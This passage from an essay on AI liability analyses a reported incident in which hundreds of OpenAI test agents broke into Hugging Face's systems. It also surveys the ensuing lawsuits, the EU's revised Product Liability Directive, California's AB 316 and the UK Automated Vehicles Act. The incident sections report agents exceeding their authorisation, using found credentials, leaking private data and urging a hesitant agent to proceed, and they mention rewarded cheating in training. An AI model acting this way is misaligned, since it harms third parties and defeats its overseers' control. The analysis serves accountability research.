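The last item is a but-for test applied to training. If a model trained without the rewarded cheating no longer attacks other companies, that part of the training was a cause, and investigators can ask who designed it and what they knew. But retraining a large model is very expensive, and METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It suggests publishing the basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

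Even a full root-cause investigation of this kind would mainly examine the models. In Tempe, the NTSB examined both the software and how Uber supervised its drivers, and the findings on supervision did more to show what the company could have known. A comparable inquiry at OpenAI would need the messages between staff from late May to 7 July as well as the agents' transcripts.

### Seven hundred agents and one decision

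We can calculate each agent's degree of responsibility for the attack if we guess how many agents were needed. Suppose that any 350 of the 700 agents could have broken in, but no fewer. One agent's participation is then decisive only if 350 others hold back, so that exactly 350 take part, including that agent. So k = 350, and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(350 + 1) = 1/351, or about 0.3%.

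Without the decision to run the test, none of the agents would have been there, so k = 0 and the decision's degree of responsibility is 1. The Shapley value also gives the decision a much larger share than any single agent. If the break-in required the decision and at least 350 agents, the decision gets 351/701, or just over half, and each agent gets 1/1,402.

Nobody knows whether 350 is the right number. If ten agents would have been enough, each one's degree would fall to 1/691, and if the attack needed all 700, each would have a degree of 1. The agents were also not interchangeable. One found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that others then used. If no other agent would have found any, that agent's contribution was a but-for cause by itself. We could find out only by rerunning the agents, and the main model is not accessible. Audita would be far too slow to calculate exact grades for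 so many candidate causes.

The decision's score of 1 doesn't depend on the guess, but OpenAI made several decisions. It chose tasks that no model had solved, switched off safeguards and resumed the tests on 7 July. Resuming the tests was a but-for cause of this attack, and the other two decisions may have been. Flaws in Hugging Face's own systems may also have been but-for causes, in which case Hugging Face would score 1 too. The measure doesn't distinguish a company that tests dangerous agents from one with an undiscovered software flaw, so we need to consider their duties to tell them apart.

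### Are copies of one model separate parties?

The figure of 1/351 comes from counting each of the 700 agents as a separate party. But about 665 of them were copies of the internal model, and the other 35 or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting each model as one party gives very different results.

| How we count | Decision to run the test | Internal model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent is a party | 1 | 1/351 for each copy | 1/351 for each copy |
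| Each model is a party | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the internal model, only 35 agents would have been left, too few to break in. Because the internal model was involved, there were enough agents to break in regardless of what GPT-5.6 Sol did. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore no longer counts as even a small contributor, although its agents did some harm, such as copying private Hugging Face data into a public dataset.

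Investigators have good reason to count the copies separately, because they had different tasks, saw different information and did different things. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Another thought it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused until a different agent told it to go ahead. An investigator who treated them as one agent could not say which of them did what, or what information each had seen.

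The argument for counting them as one party is that their choices share a cause. Applying Chockler and Halpern's formula means imagining that 350 agents hold back while another goes ahead. That is easy to imagine with voters, who decide independently, but copies of one model share the same training and will often make the same choice in similar circumstances. Their failures are linked, like those of a self-driving car's redundant sensors, which all work poorly in fog. Audita assumes that all influence between parties passes through the record, but shared training is an influence that no message would reveal.

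Counting the copies separately would also let anyone dilute responsibility by starting more copies of a program, which should not be possible. If OpenAI had run ten times as many copies and 7,000 had joined the attack, with 350 still enough, each copy's degree of responsibility would have fallen to 1/6,651.

It is probably best to treat the copies as separate when reconstructing events and as one when looking for the cause in training. If 700 cars crash because they share a badly designed brake, investigators have to examine each crash, but the same design is at fault in all of them. The comparison is imperfect because these agents persuaded each other to join in, which brakes cannot do. Either way, the copies own nothing and owe no legal duties, so a victim has to seek redress from the company.

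### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the defendants are OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems, or causing its agents to enter them, without permission. It is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and cites AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

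*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST's argument is about people's decisions to switch off safeguards and to assign tasks that the agents could not solve as intended. These choices have a degree of responsibility of up to 1, and a judge won't need to know which of the 700 agents did what.

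Proving knowledge will be harder. The table of dates shows that staff knew about earlier misbehaviour, but not that anyone expected an attack on another company. Willful blindness usually means deliberately avoiding facts one strongly suspects, whereas failing to pass on a warning may only be careless. Internal messages could settle this, but neither published report was designed to disclose them.

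LASST wants an injunction, not damages. The court order would forbid OpenAI to access computers without authorisation or to continue the practices that led to the attack. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST has to show that it was harmed itself. It says that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. This claim may be the weakest part of its case. There are no public reports of a ruling so far.

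California filed its own suit on 16 November. Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). His office also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a statement in which Bonta describes the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the suit appeared to single it out for something every major AI lab had encountered.

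The two sides also disagree about the evidence. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California now alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). If that is accurate, three invited researchers saw far more of the agents' records than California obtained by subpoena.

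| Question | What the published evidence shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what? | OpenAI's agents carried out the attack; roughly how many, and in what order | Which people approved the test's design and its resumption |
| Would the outcome have differed? | Without the resumed tests, this attack would not have happened | How much the safeguards, impossible tasks and training each mattered |
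| What could each party have known? | Some OpenAI staff knew of similar misbehaviour from late May | What their managers knew, and when |
| What duty did each have? | Little, because the audit did not cover it | Whether resuming the tests was reasonable, which a court may have to decide |
| Can an opposing party trust the record? | Outsiders checked most of the agents' transcripts | OpenAI chose the scope and holds the rest |

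OpenAI's decision to invite outside investigators has already helped its opponents. LASST's complaint repeats figures METR had published a month earlier for how many agents communicated and how many attacked. Another company in the same position may decide it is safer to keep investigators out, and METR's voluntary arrangement would not prevent that.

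## Laws that assign liability without an explanation

If a legislature decides in advance who pays, victims can win in court without knowing what happened inside the machine, and a company gains less by keeping investigators out. This is the best reply to the claim that fair compensation depends on better explanations, proofs or audits.

For some other dangers, the law already assigns liability without requiring an explanation. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil mentions a person hit by rubble from blasting and another whose hand a neighbour's pet tiger bites off. Both can claim compensation even if the blaster or the tiger's owner took reasonable precautions. Lawyers call this strict liability, and some forms are stricter than others.

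| Basis of the claim | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant breached a duty of care, and the breach caused the harm |
| Defective product | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity caused the harm |

Weil would apply the last rule to the development of the most advanced AI. The European Union has chosen the middle rule for products in general, including AI.

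### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that a company first places on the EU market or puts into service from that day on. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so two identical robots sold a week apart may fall under different laws.

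Under the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software now counts as a product, and AI developers count as manufacturers. The preamble explicitly includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

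A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider its design, its instructions, its ability to learn after sale and how people will foreseeably use it, including when their concentration lapses. A manufacturer can't escape liability just by listing every possible danger in the manual.

The preamble also addresses the problem Matthias raised in 2004. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. If the robot pet in his example taught itself to gallop and injured a child, the family could claim compensation from the manufacturer even though nobody had programmed it to gallop.

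### An injury on the pavement

Suppose in March 2027 a delivery robot swerves on a pavement in Lisbon and knocks over a pedestrian, Marta, who breaks her hip. Her losses come to €90,000. An American company made the robot, a Portuguese importer brought it into the EU in January, a small firm supplied the navigation software, and a courier company operates it. Marta has a hospital report and a passer-by's video, but she doesn't know why the robot swerved.

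Marta first has to choose whom to sue. The manufacturer is liable if the robot was defective, and so is the importer, because the manufacturer is outside the EU. The software firm is liable too if its software made the robot defective. She can claim the whole €90,000 from any of them. The courier company is not liable under the directive merely for using the robot, though she may have a negligence claim against it under national law.

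She can then ask for evidence, and if she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include the robot's logs, test reports and complaints about similar swerves. The court can require the company to present the material in an understandable form and can limit who sees trade secrets. Under the preamble, courts should also protect legally privileged material, so a company might still withhold internal tests, as Workday did.

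Marta normally has to prove the defect, but the court must presume one in four situations:

| The court presumes a defect if | How this could happen in Marta's case |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it must disclose | The manufacturer refuses to hand over the logs |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | An inspection finds that the robot lacks a required emergency stop |
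| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The video shows the robot veering into her on an otherwise empty pavement |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect is likely | Nobody can interpret the navigation network, but other robots of this model have swerved the same way |

In the last situation, Marta doesn't have to explain how the AI works, or even why it makes her case hard to prove. Once she establishes a defect, the court also presumes that it caused her injury if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of injury. A broken hip is a typical result of a robot swerving into a pedestrian.

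The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. It can also reduce what it owes by showing that Marta was partly at fault, but not by blaming a third party. A similar rule in Florida would have made Tesla liable for all $129 million of the Key Largo victims' compensatory damages instead of 33%.

Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the manufacturer controlled the product. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates. It could hardly call the rounding errors that Jia and Rinard exposed in 2020 undiscoverable, even if none of its engineers had read their paper. Member states can remove this defence for some products.

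If the video shows an empty pavement, Marta could win without explaining why the robot swerved. But if it shows a cyclist cutting in front of the robot just before the swerve, the malfunction is no longer obvious, and the manufacturer will say that any robot working properly would have done the same. Marta would then need to show that a defect is at least likely, perhaps by comparing the robot with others or rerunning its software on the recorded scene.

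In *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, Grozdanovski (2024) argues that disputes over harm caused by AI still need explainable AI to establish causes. That seems right for contested cases like Marta's. The directive helps her mainly by shifting more of the burden of explaining to the manufacturer. The court should still treat the manufacturer's explanation with caution, because an AI system's stated reason for swerving may not be the real one.

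### After the victim has been paid

Under the directive, the injured factory worker would also not have had to establish how responsibility was divided among the controller and the two sensors. The maker of the finished machine is liable for defective components it built in, so it would owe the worker the full $600,000 whichever parts had failed. The maker could then try to recover the money from its suppliers under national law, which would reopen the argument over whether to use equal shares or Shapley values.

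In Marta's case, the importer could likewise pay her and claim from the manufacturer, which could then claim from the software firm. The directive lets a small software firm agree in advance with a manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek repayment from it, though no contract can limit what either owes the victim.

| Question | Marta against the manufacturer | The manufacturer against the software firm |
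|---|---|---|
| Who did what? | The robot hit her, and she need not say which part failed | Whether the sensors, the software or their integration failed |
| Would the outcome have differed? | The court may presume that it would | Probably a matter for reruns and experts |
| What could each party have known? | Irrelevant, unless the manufacturer says the defect was undiscoverable | Which faults each knew of and disclosed |
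| What duty did each have? | To provide the safety the public can expect | Largely what their contract requires |
| Can an opposing party trust the record? | Withholding it counts against the manufacturer | Each may hold only part of it |

### Logs that nobody has to keep yet

The directive can only make a company disclose evidence that exists. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was supposed to help ensure that it does. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that provide or use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The two laws are meant to work together. According to the directive's preamble, courts should presume that a product is defective if the law requires it to log its operation and it cannot.

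Most duties for high-risk systems, including logging, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in writing technical standards and setting up national supervision. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even after those dates, a grace period will cover many systems that were already on the market.

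AI rules for delivery robots may have to wait for a separate measure. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that, under the July amendment, the rules for AI in machines will come mainly through machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the EU has yet to adopt the act that will add the technical duties for high-risk AI, although the general safety requirements for machinery still apply.

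So in March 2027, Marta could not rely on the AI Act's logging duties. Unless another law required a log, a manufacturer that had recorded nothing would have no logs to disclose, and their absence would not by itself create a presumption. A manufacturer without logs may be unable to rebut her case, but one that expects its logs to count against it might take that risk.

### Harms without a product claim

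Under the directive, people can claim compensation but companies cannot, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used professionally. Financial loss alone, discrimination and violations of privacy are not enough for a claim. Most of the harms in the earlier cases therefore fall outside it, including those to CK, the rejected job applicants, the company with the late tax return and Hugging Face.

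The European Commission also proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered any kind of victim and any damage that national law recognises. According to EUbusiness, courts would have presumed causality if a victim showed that someone had broken a relevant duty and that a causal link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claims still fall under national rules, which differ between countries.

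National courts can still hold companies responsible without examining the model. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling that made Google liable for the summaries its AI adds to search results. The court rejected the argument that users can check the summaries themselves, and called them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Publishing the summaries was enough to make Google liable, regardless of why the model wrote them.

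### One defence that California has banned

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, takes a narrower approach. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Labour unions supported the bill, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* lists the industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

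The ban leaves every other defence available, so defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to make this clear, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

If Marta's accident had happened in San Diego, California's AB 316 would have barred the software firm from arguing in its defense that the robot had decided to swerve by itself. The firm could still have argued that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the swerve, or that the courier company had sent the robot out with a dirty sensor. AB 316 has no rule for dividing the damages between the two companies.

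Arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm comes close to the banned defence that the AI acted alone, because a system's autonomy is often the reason its developer did not foresee what it would do. But the foreseeability argument depends on what people knew rather than on the machine, so an old test report or an ignored warning can refute it. OpenAI can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable in the lawsuit that cites AB 316.

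### A responsible company named in advance

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a company responsible for each self-driving car before the car is allowed on the road, so responsibility doesn't depend on knowing why a particular car crashed. This company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for keeping the car safe and law-abiding. It must be of good repute and financially sound, and its name goes into a public register. If a car can travel without anyone in charge, the government can also require a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems on the journey.

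The Act also makes the person in the driver's seat immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while it is driving itself. The car can prompt the person to take over, but it must give them enough time and must cope safely if nobody responds. Porter and colleagues warned against giving drivers the impossible task of taking over instantly, and this rule largely prevents it.

The immunity applies only to self-driving vehicles, and a vehicle counts as self-driving only if nobody has to watch the road in order to step in immediately. Safety drivers like Vasquez and people using driver assistance like McGee would get no protection, although they are the most likely to end up in a moral crumple zone. A person claiming immunity must also prove that the self-driving feature was switched on, so even this rule depends on a reliable record.

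Victims can usually claim from an insurer. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that insurers cover civil claims under a 2018 law, and that the government can also order a regulated company to provide redress if it broke the rules.

Separate inspectors will investigate what caused an incident, but not who is to blame. They can demand information, search premises and seize equipment, and obstructing them is a crime. METR's researchers at OpenAI had none of these powers. Inspectors may report facts from which others could infer blame, but may not give an opinion on it. This should make engineers more willing to talk, while leaving prosecutors and courts to decide who is to blame. Whether courts can use the reports will depend on regulations, and if these follow the American rule for the NTSB, victims may have to pay for a second investigation.

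All this is still mostly a plan. Carrilho, writing in September 2026, reports that the government aims to implement the Act fully in 2027.

### Incentives, and companies that cannot pay

The case for strict liability rests on preventing harm as well as compensating for it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks before it releases a system. Suppose a manufacturer's robots injure ten people a year, at €90,000 each, and a better sensor costing €500,000 a year would prevent eight of the injuries. If every victim can claim without proving negligence, the sensor saves the company €720,000 a year, which is more than it costs. If victims must prove negligence and only one in five can, the saving falls to €144,000 and the company loses money by buying the sensor.

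In the United States, the question is now whether existing law is strict enough. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, while experts doubt that current law covers agents that act against their owners' wishes. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds serious gaps, especially in the liability of companies that develop the underlying models.

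Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who thinks it is premature to rely on existing tort law because the norms for AI are still forming. Frazier also worries that different rules in each state would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers. His point about norms is a good objection to negligence, since a court cannot easily say what a careful developer would do when the industry hasn't worked it out. It is a weaker objection to strict liability, which does not require a standard of care. It applies partly to the EU's rule, because judges still have to decide how much safety the public can expect from a delivery robot.

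Many victims also want more than a payment. Marta could receive her €90,000 without learning why the robot swerved, whether anyone at the company had ignored a warning, or whether the fault has been fixed. The directive compensates people for harm in what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a culpability gap, without finding a culprit. That is fair if nobody was at fault, but if a manager knew about the swerving and kept the robots running, paying for the injury leaves the most serious wrong unexamined.

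Strict liability is also worth little against a company that has no money. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. It allows, but does not oblige, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. The UK's check on financial soundness is a better safeguard, though no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

For disasters of that size, a post from the legal research group LawAI suggests making companies pay punitive damages after smaller, related incidents, while they can still afford them. The author admits that this fails if a smaller incident is unlikely to come first. The proposal also brings back the need for an explanation, because a court could award these damages only if it knew how close the smaller incident had come to catastrophe, and it could not learn that from the amount of harm done.
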